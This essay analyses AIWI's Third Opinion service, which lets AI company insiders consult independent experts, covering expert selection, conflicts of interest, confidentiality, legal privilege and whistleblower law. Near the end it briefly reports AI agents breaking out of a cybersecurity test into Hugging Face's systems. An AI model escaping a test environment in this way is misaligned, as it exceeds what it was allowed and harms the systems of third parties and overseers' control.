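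The insider's knowledge seems too valuable to give up, and AIWI can limit the bias in simple ways. It could choose at least half of the panel itself. It could also ask Ana to predict each nominee's answer before it contacts anyone. If she expects them all to share her view, AIWI should add someone she expects to disagree. Ana should be able to veto anyone who might expose her, but not someone whose opinions she dislikes.

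AIWI's rules currently give insiders a broader veto. By default, insiders do not learn who the experts are, but they can refuse to let an expert see their question unless they know the expert's name. Experts can decline to be named, so an insider who insists on names may lose some of the best candidates.

### How can a non-expert judge between experts?

Suppose Ana's two biologists disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in a 2001 paper, where he asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe. He considered five kinds of evidence:

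1. The arguments that the experts give, including how well each answers the other.
2. Whether other experts agree with them.
3. What qualified people think of the experts, including their credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Goldman warned that a novice may be unable to follow experts' arguments and may mistake fluency for knowledge. He also thought that agreement among many experts counts for little if they all repeat one person's view. He was more hopeful about track records, because a novice can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

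Ana is a novice in only some of these subjects. She can follow an argument about how training changes a model, and may well spot a mistake in it, but she has no such advantage in laboratory biology or consumer law. She also risks becoming overconfident in those areas because of her skill in another, or preferring the biologist who talks most like an engineer.

Third Opinion's secrecy makes the problem harder. If Ana doesn't know who the experts are, she cannot check their credentials, interests or track records herself. She can read their arguments and see whether they agree, but must trust AIWI for the rest. She could also ask AIWI to put each biologist's main objection to the other, without names, and see who has a good reply.

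### Does reputation predict accuracy?

An intermediary that vouches for experts will probably rely on reputation, publications and experience, as Okoli and Pawlowski did in their rankings. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well these predict accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, whose experience ranged from almost none to decades.

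Participants first rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and one another to answer the questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. For each, they gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. They answered again near the end of the workshop, usually after discussing their differences.

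Participants' ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and the two matched well even in groups where people had heard only a one-minute introduction from each participant. But the ratings barely predicted accuracy. The correlation between rating and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 on the first answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 on the second, and none of these correlations was statistically significant.

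Reputation may still predict accuracy slightly. When the workshops are weighted by size, the average correlation between experts' ratings and their accuracy is about 0.18 in both rounds. That would explain about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Five to ten questions also give only a crude measure of a person's accuracy, which tends to hide a real relationship. But the groups included near-novices, which should have made accuracy easier to predict from reputation.

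In all but one workshop, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as the answer of its highest-rated member, or better. So AIWI would probably do better to find Ana three competent biologists than to spend the same weeks pursuing a famous one.

### Testing experts with known answers

Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people was to test them. They based their questions partly on the work of Roger Cooke, who developed a method for weighting experts by their performance. In this method, an organiser asks experts the questions of real interest along with some whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

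The organiser then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration is how closely the expert's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and it can be zero if calibration is very poor.

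Testing an expert's calibration takes more questions than a volunteer might expect. Ten questions will identify a very poor judge, but they cannot reliably separate a good one from a mediocre one. On ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's 90% ranges will miss the truth at least three times about 7% of the time. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will miss two or fewer about 38% of the time.

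For Ana's technical question, AIWI could ask the experts how much earlier model updates changed scores on biological tests, using results they had not seen. Experts might object to being tested, although only one of Burgman's 124 original participants refused to provide estimates. The harder problem is that someone who predicts test scores well may be no better at judging whether a change in those scores is dangerous.

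### Domain experts against skilled forecasters

A panel can also include people who are good at prediction in general. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the two groups.

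The two groups were almost equally accurate. Even the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so combining forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

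Superforecasters and domain experts both badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and domain experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

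A later comparison on biology favoured the superforecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial with 153 novices. The trial tested whether the language models of mid-2025 helped novices complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Only 5.2% of novices with language models completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% for the group with models, and the median virologist 40%. The samples were small, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

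These results suggest giving subject experts and forecasters different jobs. A virologist can tell Ana which laboratory steps are hard and what a model would have to explain. A good forecaster is at least as likely as the virologist to give her a sensible probability. AI systems might eventually do the forecaster's job, since they had probably matched superforecasters on one benchmark by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

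Even a good record is a limited guide to catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about existential risk. If one of Ana's experts thinks skipping the test could contribute to a catastrophe and another thinks this is absurd, she probably can't tell from their past scores whom to believe.

### Ethical and legal questions

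Cooke's method needs an answer key. On Ana's ethical question, whoever wrote the key would have to decide when breaking a promise is wrong, and experts would then score well by agreeing with that person. An intermediary can check whether an ethicist gets the facts right and states the opposing view fairly, but doing well on both would not show that the ethicist's conclusion is correct.

Legal questions are somewhat easier to test, because courts eventually decide some of them. An intermediary could ask lawyers to predict the results of recent cases. But few courts have ruled on published AI safety commitments, and skill at predicting contract disputes may not carry over to a new statute. Much of a lawyer's value to Ana would also come from noticing which facts matter, which a prediction score would not measure.

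For both questions, Ana has to rely mostly on the experts' reasons. She could ask the lawyer which provision applies and how the company's lawyer would reply, and ask the ethicist what change in the facts would reverse their answer. She can judge much of what they say without training in law or philosophy, because she knows the facts better than the experts do.

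## Independence and conflicts of interest

An independent expert has no tie to anyone with a stake in the answer, a neutral expert has not already taken a side, and a competent expert knows the subject. An expert can have some of these qualities without the others. A biologist at Ana's own company might know more than anyone about the test the company skipped, and might judge the matter fairly, but is not independent. A retired professor who has campaigned for years against AI in biology could be fully independent but far from neutral.

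The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set up a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce the AI Act. Members must meet separate criteria for expertise, for independence from AI providers, and for impartiality and objectivity.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias an expert's judgement for or against the organisation concerned. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) defines it more broadly, to include any interest that people could reasonably perceive as compromising, even if it has no effect.

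### Which ties count?

Third Opinion's test rules out anyone with a job or any "meaningful" involvement at a "related" organisation, but does not define "meaningful" or "related". AIWI only gives examples of people who could pass: academics, think-tank staff, lawyers and independent researchers.

Anyone employed by Ana's company is clearly not independent. The case of a researcher whose grant comes from one of the company's investors is much less clear. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, also funds a lot of AI safety work. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve people evaluated grants for him in one 2025 round. They included Nathan Labenz, who has donated to AIWI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel. These connections are not evidence of bias, and the field is small enough that banning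 every indirect connection would exclude many of the people who know most about it.

Candidates for the EU panel must declare their interests on a standard form. The table compares what they must declare with the ties that matter most in AI.

| Tie | Likely effect on the expert's answer | What EU candidates declare |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or consulting fees | Favours the company that pays | Any in the past five years |
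| Equity | Favours the company, and a former employee may also fear losing it | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes |
| Research grants | Favours the funder | Any in the past five years, including grants to the candidate's institution |
| Research access, such as early or free use of a model | Discourages criticism that could end the access | Non-monetary support in the past five years |
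| A hoped-for job | Favours every company the expert would like to join | Nothing specific |
| Work for a competitor | Harms the rival, or defends a practice that both companies share | Same as salary |
| Friendship | Favours the friend | Interests of a spouse, parents and children, but nothing specific about friends |
| A public commitment for or against a company | Favours whatever the expert has already said | Testimony for an organisation, and posts that involved defending an opinion |

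The form ends by asking about anything else that could undermine independence, so an honest candidate can mention a friend or a job application there.

An expert's hope of working for a frontier AI company is probably the hardest tie to detect, since it leaves no record until the expert applies. Such hopes may also be common among young researchers, whose knowledge is often the most recent. An intermediary could ask candidates for the panel whether they have discussed a job with such a company in the past year.

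Dependence on a company for research access is easier to discover but just as awkward. People who evaluate AI models need access to them, and a company can withdraw it from an evaluator it dislikes. Labenz thought OpenAI's staff were threatening to do this to METR.

A competitor's employee may be inclined to defend a company's practices as well as to criticize them. If Ana asks someone at a rival company whether it is acceptable to skip a biological test after a small update, and the rival also skips the test, that person has a reason to reassure her.

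Public commitments differ from the other ties because they mostly affect neutrality. An expert who has written that companies must test every update may have reached that view by studying the evidence. Excluding everyone with a published opinion would remove the people who have thought hardest about the question, so it seems better to balance them with experts who have argued the opposite.

### Screening without the employer's name

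AIWI asks only what type of organisation an insider works for, so it knows that Ana works at a frontier AI company but not which one. To be sure that no expert has a tie to her employer, it has to exclude people with ties to any frontier AI company.

Suppose AIWI has a list of 40 people who could answer Ana's technical question. The numbers below are invented, and each person appears only under their strongest tie. The last column shows how many people would be left if AIWI knew Ana's employer. AIWI would still exclude everyone who works for a frontier company, including rivals, but would apply the other exclusions only to people tied to Ana's company. I calculated the column as if those ties were spread evenly over six companies, the number in AIWI's second survey.

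| AIWI excludes people who | Excluded | Left | Left if AIWI knew the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (full list) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| work for or advise a frontier company | 12 | 28 | 28 |
| hold equity in one | 6 | 22 | 27 |
| have a grant or free model access from one | 12 | 10 | 25 |
| want a job at one, or have a close friend there | 6 | 4 | 24 |

Protecting the employer's name therefore rules out 20 of the 24 candidates AIWI could otherwise have used. If half of the remaining four are too busy, Ana gets two experts. The loss is somewhat smaller if candidates tend to have ties to several companies. With two companies each, AIWI could use 20 candidates if it knew the employer, so secrecy would rule out 16.

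Strict screening for independence can easily make a panel less competent, so the four experts who pass it are also unlikely to be the best four. Someone who has never worked with a frontier AI company, taken its money or used its unreleased models may have little recent experience of the tests Ana is asking about.

### Exclude or disclose?

People argued about the same trade-off when the EU was setting up its panel. Two members of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the Commission to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). They argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators, and that conflicts would be impossible to manage in such an environment. They did not expect exclusion to cause a shortage of experts, since the Commission and EU countries already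 fund excellent academics.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, took nearly the opposite view in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He wrote that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work. He thought this was acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial.

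One of ICCL's reasons was that AI companies could successfully challenge the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. This hardly applies to Ana, since nobody can take her to court for weighing an expert's opinion badly, but ICCL's worry about industry money applies to her in full.

Zenner's solution works better for the EU than for Ana. Five members with industry ties are a small minority on a panel of 60, but on a panel of three, even one such expert gives a third of the answers. Ana therefore has more reason than the Commission to insist on independence, but she has far fewer experts to choose from.

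A sensible compromise would be to exclude people who have a job or contract with any frontier company, or equity in one, and to disclose weaker ties. In the invented example, this leaves 22 candidates instead of four. Employees and contractors have the most to lose from criticising a company, and those at Ana's company might also recognise her question.

AIWI could then tell Ana, alongside each answer, which companies the expert has ties to. She could discount answers from people tied to her own employer without telling AIWI which ones. This is safer than letting her reject such people in advance, because if she turned down everyone with ties to one company and nobody else, AIWI could guess where she worked. The descriptions of these ties would have to be vague enough to protect experts who want to stay anonymous.

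Ana might still find it hard to know how much to discount an expert's answer, but it helps to consider whether the answer favours her company. If an expert with a grant from the company says the missing test is nothing to worry about, she should be a little sceptical. If the same expert thinks it is serious, the grant makes that answer more convincing.

### How the EU panel handles conflicts

The EU panel's rules are a useful comparison because they cover the same kind of expertise, although the panel advises regulators rather than insiders. During their renewable two-year term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past employment does not disqualify them. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is on the European Commission's list of members.

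Officials review each candidate's declaration of interests. The European Commission tells candidates that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict and does not automatically disqualify them. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the candidate, or appoint them but keep them out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules and replace them from a reserve list.

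For each task, the European Commission consults the panel's chair and may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. When it chooses them, it has to consider possible conflicts of interest again, as well as expertise and availability. A member with a research grant from Google could therefore advise on OpenAI's models but stay out of a task about Google's. AIWI cannot do this for Ana because, unlike the Commission, it does not know which company is involved.

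According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. Most work in academia, and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The Commission has published their biographies and declarations of interest, so a journalist or a rival company can check them for omissions. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models and on recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the development of better AI.

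Third Opinion has no published equivalent of the declaration form, the €10,000 threshold or the second check. AIWI could easily copy some of this by asking every candidate to fill in a one-page declaration covering all the frontier companies before showing them a question. The declaration would reveal nothing about the insider, and candidates would have to think about ties they might otherwise forget.

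Public scrutiny is much harder to copy because AIWI keeps its experts' names secret. If an expert conceals a consulting contract, AIWI may never find out, and neither Ana nor anyone else could notice. AIWI could partly make up for this by having an outsider, such as a lawyer bound to secrecy, review a sample of declarations each year.

### Is AIWI itself independent?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises unsure insiders and also campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection. In July 2025, it issued a press release criticising Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral for not publishing their whistleblowing policies (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025). More than 35 organisations joined the campaign, according to the annual report of AIWI's host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (*Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025*). Anthropic later published its policy. Whistleblower-Netzwerk also met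 European Commission officials and helped persuade them to open the AI Office's reporting channel.

AIWI uses its research in its campaigning. The show notes for Koch's interview on The Cognitive Revolution promoted the campaign with the finding that 100% of surveyed insiders wanted companies to publish these policies. The finding came from AIWI's own survey, which has no published sample size.

A campaigning organisation like AIWI could unintentionally bias a consultation. AIWI helps word Ana's question and choose her experts, and people who work on corporate misconduct every day may find an alarming interpretation more natural. A serious case would also support AIWI's argument that insiders need better protection.

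AIWI says it has no ties to any AI company, government or other organisation that would create a conflict of interest. It also says it is not an enemy of the companies, doesn't push insiders towards disclosure, and shares the companies' interest in avoiding false alarms. The last point is a good one, because a few groundless leaks could discredit whistleblowers in general. AIWI's promise not to act without the insider's consent also limits what it could gain from a dramatic case.

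But this mostly supports AIWI's independence, and the concern is its neutrality. On the same page, AIWI says that under current incentives, only exceptionally capable leaders can resist the short-term benefits of skimping on safety. That may well be true, but Ana should know that her intermediary holds this view of how AI companies tend to behave.

Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which hosts Third Opinion, described it in its *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024* as a platform where AI staff can report misconduct and legal violations as well as discuss ethical concerns with experts. Its 2025 report also refers to whistleblowers submitting reports for experts to examine. This is probably loose wording for a general audience, but an employer's lawyer could quote it against an insider who says they were only asking for advice.

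AIWI's money comes almost entirely from donations. The host's accounts for 2025 show that AIWI received €224,405 from a donor-advised fund at the National Philanthropic Trust and €40,781 in other donations, and spent €159,981. In a donor-advised fund, a donor gives money to a charity and then recommends where the charity should send it. The accounts name the charity but not the donor, so the original source of about 85% of AIWI's donations that year is not public. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in Germany's lobby register, names the trust's UK branch and confirms that the grant was specifically for AIWI.

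An outsider cannot check whether AIWI's anonymous donor holds shares in a frontier company or has a grudge against one, although AIWI may know who the donor is, and donors often have innocent reasons for wanting privacy. Other AI non-profits make conflicts of interest easier to check. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, and the AI Now Institute accepts no money from corporate donors.

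AIWI could address much of this concern by stating, without naming anyone, whether any major donor works for or has invested in a frontier AI company. It could also keep the people who run its campaigns out of individual consultations, though this may be difficult with so small a team (its team page lists ten people, three of them volunteers).

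## What confidentiality binds, and what it cannot prevent

Ana has to trust AIWI to choose her experts well, and trust both AIWI and the experts to keep quiet. Confidentiality, anonymity and legal privilege can each help, but any of them can fail even if the others work.

Confidentiality is a duty not to pass something on. It binds only people who have accepted it, and it depends on their honesty. Anonymity means nobody can tell who asked. It protects Ana even from dishonest people, but one careless detail can end it permanently. Legal privilege, unlike a private promise, holds even against a court.

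Third Opinion offers Ana confidentiality and anonymity, but probably not legal privilege. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of organisations that support whistleblowers, warns that AIWI's own guidance conversations are not privileged and could come out in later legal proceedings. It asks people to leave out all details of their concern. The same warning probably applies to Third Opinion's conversations, since AIWI is not acting as anyone's lawyer.

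The table shows what everyone would know if Ana's consultation went to plan.

| Stage | Ana | AIWI | Experts | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she writes | The facts | Nothing | Nothing | The facts |
| Submission and call | The facts | Her first wording, her type of employer, and her voice if she accepts a call | Nothing | Nothing new |
| Recruitment | Which experts or kinds of expert AIWI will approach | The final question and the candidates' names | Perhaps the topic, then the question once they accept the terms | Nothing new |
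| Answers | The answers, and names if the experts agree | The question, answers and names | The question and their own answers | Nothing new |
| After deletion | Whatever she saved | The experts' names, and what staff remember | Whatever they kept | Whatever Ana decides to raise |

The employer already knows the facts, so a leak is most dangerous when it tells the employer that someone has asked about them. An expert, who knows that someone has asked but doesn't know the facts, could therefore do more damage with a remark to a friend at Ana's company than with the same remark to a journalist.

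### What the experts promise, and when

Before seeing a question, experts accept terms in which they promise AIWI not to share the question, the answers or the fact that the question came through Third Opinion. The last promise matters because an expert could otherwise reveal a lot without quoting anything. For example, telling someone "A whistleblowing group just asked me about biological tests" would be enough to worry Ana's managers.

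Asking experts to promise confidentiality before they see the question makes sense, since they can't unread it, but it has two weaknesses. First, AIWI probably has to mention the topic to find out whether a candidate is willing to help, and a candidate who declines has promised nothing. AIWI could avoid this by getting a short promise of secrecy before naming the topic. Second, experts agree to the terms without knowing the question. A lawyer may then find that it affects one of their clients, and may have duties to that client that conflict with the terms. To deal with this, the terms could let experts withdraw after reading the question but still require them to keep it secret.

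But experts may let a question inform their research and publications, only if there is no risk that an outsider could work out that they had a conversation through Third Opinion, or that a conversation with someone from another organisation inspired the work. AIWI argues that a stricter promise would not be feasible, since suitable experts tend to be working on related questions already.

Commercial confidentiality terms often handle prior knowledge differently. Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions* requires each party to protect the other's information against unauthorised use as well as disclosure, but exempts information the recipient already had. Under such a clause, Ana's biologist could continue existing work but might have to show that a new idea did not come from Ana's question. Few academics would accept this for a short consultation, so AIWI's more permissive rule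 is probably the realistic one.

It does leave Ana with a risk. If the biologist publishes an article about companies that skip tests after small updates, and it appears three weeks after Ana's question, her managers may wonder what prompted it. The biologist could honestly think that nothing in the article points to a conversation. Waiting six months to publish on the exact point would help, although an expert with a half-written article would find it hard to agree to that.

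### Tor, GlobaLeaks and deletion

Insiders reach Third Opinion through Tor, which passes each connection through several relays so that no single relay can reveal both who is connecting and what they are connecting to. The submission form runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and non-profits use to receive anonymous reports. AIWI runs its own copy on a dedicated server in Germany, because strangers on a shared machine could exploit flaws in its processor. AIWI encrypts the disks and the data in the database.

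AIWI's staff read submissions on computers running QubesOS, an operating system that divides a machine into isolated compartments, so a malicious file that infects one should not reach the others. On calls, AIWI uses anonymous calling software and tells insiders to leave the camera off and not to give their real name. The staff still hear the insider's voice, which someone might recognise in so small a field. An insider worried about this could ask to communicate only in writing.

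AIWI deletes a conversation after 21 days of inactivity, which is also how long the experts took to answer in its example. It is unclear whether logging in counts as activity. AIWI tells insiders to check for answers every three to five days, and sending a short message each time would remove any doubt.

The deletion rule covers AIWI's system, but AIWI describes no deadline for experts to destroy their own copies. An expert who receives the question by email may keep it for years without thinking about it. AIWI could reduce this risk by having experts read and answer questions inside GlobaLeaks.

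### How secrecy can fail

An expert may break confidentiality, and each additional expert makes a leak more likely. If each expert has a 2% chance of mentioning the question to someone they shouldn't, the chance of a leak is 2% with one expert and about 11% with six (1 − 0.98⁶). Splitting Ana's concern into separate questions limits what any one expert can reveal, but it takes more experts. AIWI could make leaks traceable by giving each expert a slightly different wording, as some companies do with sensitive memos. But this would make the answers harder to compare, since experts can disagree just because their questions were worded differently.

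An expert may also guess the source and tell nobody. This does not break the promises that AIWI describes, because they only cover what experts pass on. But the guess may affect the expert's answer, or how they treat Ana's company later. Under US health privacy rules, researchers who receive certain patient data must promise not to identify or contact the patients. AIWI could easily add a similar promise, which would also forbid experts from investigating out of curiosity.

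Tor and encryption cannot help if the employer controls the device, because monitoring software on a work laptop can record a question as Ana types it, before it is encrypted. AIWI therefore tells insiders never to use a work machine, and suggests starting a trusted private one with Tails, an operating system designed to leave no traces. It also recommends a public network that the insider does not use regularly. Tor hides what someone does online, but the network's operator can often see that they are using Tor. In 2013, a Harvard student sent bomb threats through Tor, and according to an FBI affidavit, the university found that he had used Tor on its wireless network in the hours beforehand. AIWI concedes that it cannot guarantee anyone's safety, and that many of the weak points are on the insider's side.

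Of the ways confidentiality can fail, a court order is the one AIWI can do least about once it happens. At the launch, OAISIS accepted that a court could force it to hand over conversations it had not yet deleted. Working out which court could do so is complicated, because the server is in Germany, a privacy notice for one of AIWI's mailing lists gives a London address, and many of the experts and employers are American. English courts can order a third party innocently mixed up in someone's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. An American employer might find it easier to demand documents held by an expert in California than those on a server in Germany.

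An order can only compel the handover of records that exist, and because AIWI does not need to know Ana's name or employer, it may hold little beyond the question and the answers. Her first wording of the question is the most dangerous document because she wrote it before anyone helped her remove identifying details. She should therefore rework it before submitting it, even though AIWI will rework it again. Routine deletion also helps, but only before the order arrives, since deleting evidence afterwards could be illegal.

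The employer may not need AIWI's records. If it sues Ana, its lawyers can ask her under oath whether she consulted anyone outside the company, and she would have to tell the truth.

### What can an anonymous insider do about a leak?

Suppose Ana's biologist tells a friend about her question, the news reaches her managers, and Ana loses her job. She would face at least three obstacles to getting anything from the biologist.

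She may not know who the biologist is, because AIWI does not share experts' names by default. Even if she found out, she would have to prove that the leak came from the biologist and not from another expert, AIWI or her own laptop.

She may also have no right to sue. The experts accept AIWI's terms, so the contract appears to be between them and AIWI. German and English law both allow a contract to give rights to someone who did not sign it and is described but not named. Third Opinion's terms could therefore give every insider an enforceable right while they remain anonymous. AIWI's public summary mentions no such right, and no penalty for an expert who breaks the terms.

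Finally, to sue, Ana would normally have to reveal her identity to the court and to the biologist. This matters less if her employer has already identified her, but if the leak exposed only the question, suing would also reveal that she asked it.

AIWI could sue in her place, but its own financial loss would be small, and an award based on that loss would not compensate Ana. A fixed penalty in the contract, for example €5,000 payable to a fund for insiders, would make enforcement easier. But some experts would refuse to sign, particularly those helping out of goodwill, and even a large penalty would be tiny compared with the equity a frontier company employee can lose. Ana should choose what to include in her question as though she had no remedy for a breach.

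### Can a clean question breach a non-disclosure agreement?

Third Opinion makes sense only if insiders can use it without breaking their contracts. The argument that they can goes roughly like this:

1. Ana's agreement forbids her only to disclose confidential information.
2. Her question contains no confidential information.
3. Nothing else that she does during the consultation discloses any.
4. Therefore, the consultation cannot breach her agreement.

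The conclusion follows, but each premise can be false. Premise 1 depends on the contract. An agreement may restrict the use of confidential information as well as its disclosure, as Epoch AI's consultation terms do. Ana used her knowledge of the skipped test when she decided what to ask, and her employer could call this an unauthorised use. That would be an aggressive argument, since she used the fact only to think about whether something was wrong, but she would probably rather not have to fight it in court. A question that implied criticism of the company could also cause trouble under a non-disparagement clause, as it would have under OpenAI's former terms. Some employers also require approval before staff discuss their work with outsiders.

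Premise 2 depends on what counts as confidential and on what a reader can infer. Under terms as broad as those in OpenAI's exit papers, asking a question that revealed a company practice could be a breach even if the question contained nothing technical. The question "When does an earlier test result stop being informative?" reveals very little, but anyone who can guess the company would learn about a practice from "May a company skip a promised biological test after a small update?"

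Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. AIWI is an outsider, so the first wording, the call and the follow-up questions all count as disclosures. In AIWI's example, Tom's first wording implies that his lab may not publish its evals, which he wanted to keep secret. He may already have disclosed this by the time AIWI helps him reword the question.

So a carefully worded threshold question probably does not breach an agreement that covers only disclosure, though it could. Avoiding a breach also may not protect Ana from dismissal, because most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. OpenAI removed Labenz for talking to outsiders even though he had signed no non-disclosure agreement.

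Trade secret law adds another risk. According to LawAI, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has since 2016 given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ana could therefore describe the skipped test to a lawyer if she suspected that skipping it was illegal, but she would not have this immunity if she described it to a biologist.

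### Bringing an expert under a lawyer's privilege

A lawyer may not understand the skipped test without a biologist's help. Sharing a privileged conversation with an outsider can destroy the privilege, but American courts make an exception for some people who help the lawyer.

The exception takes its name from *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision by the federal appeals court in New York. Louis Kovel, an accountant employed by a law firm, refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The appeals court set aside the contempt ruling. It compared an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances to an interpreter who helps a lawyer understand a client's language. Privilege could cover both, but only if the client was seeking the lawyer's advice rather than the accountant's.

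If Ana asks a biologist whether the skipped test is dangerous, she is seeking the biologist's advice, and hiring a lawyer afterwards will not make that conversation privileged. If her lawyer instead hires the biologist to explain her technical documents, so that the lawyer can tell her whether the company broke the law, the *Kovel* exception may apply.

Even then, protection is not certain. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the same court refused to protect a lawyer's conversations with an investment banker, because the banker was supplying new information rather than translating what the client had said. A conversation in which a biologist tells the lawyer how dangerous such updates generally are might be unprotected for the same reason. California's rule is worded more broadly and protects disclosure to people whose help is reasonably necessary for the purpose of the legal consultation.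 In England, conversations with an outside expert are generally privileged only if litigation is under way or reasonably expected.

This is why AIWI introduces experts to an insider's lawyers only later. The first consultation has no privilege, so it has to be done without disclosing secrets. Later, a lawyer can decide what each expert needs to know and engage them in the way most likely to make privilege apply. Insiders should ask each organisation whether privilege applies. Some that AIWI lists offer privileged consultations, but it also lists Protect, a British charity that has qualified legal staff and is not a law firm.

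Using the same experts twice saves time, but the biologist who answered Ana's abstract question will recognise it when her lawyer describes the case, and the earlier answer remains unprotected. If that answer was reassuring, the employer's lawyers would want it. A new expert could form an opinion without knowing about the first consultation, but in some specialities there may be nobody else to ask.

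### Does whistleblower law protect consultation?

The main laws an AI insider might rely on protect reports to particular recipients, which do not include independent experts.

| Law | Status | What an insider can report | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
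| Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code | In force | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| EU whistleblower law | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | A breach of the AI Act | The employer's internal channel, authorities such as the AI Office, and in limited cases the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in August 2026 | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger | The US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can act |

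SB 53 is the narrowest of these laws. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so Ana may not qualify. Its threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises it for also limiting how the harm can arise. Ana might have an easier route if her company promised the biological test in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow these frameworks, so skipping the test could be a breach that a covered employee can report. SB 53 would still not protect her for asking a biologist about the test.

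Section 1102.5 might help Ana indirectly, because it forbids retaliation against employees who report and against those whose employer believes they may report. If her managers discovered her question and dismissed her because they expected her to go to the authorities next, she might have a claim even though she had only asked for advice, provided she reasonably believed the company was breaking the law. Her position would be much weaker if they dismissed her simply for talking to an outsider.

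EU law protects people who report and "facilitators", who confidentially help someone report in a work-related context. A colleague who helps Ana write to the AI Office would probably be protected. An outside biologist who answered an abstract question before she had decided to report probably would not be, and neither would Ana until she reported. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, explicitly protects workers who disclose wrongdoing while getting legal advice, but those who disclose the same facts to a technical expert would have to meet much stricter conditions to be protected.

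The American bill would fill a different gap by protecting employees who warn the government about dangers that may not involve breaking any law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because the danger may not have involved breaking any law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the bill's best chance of reaching a vote.

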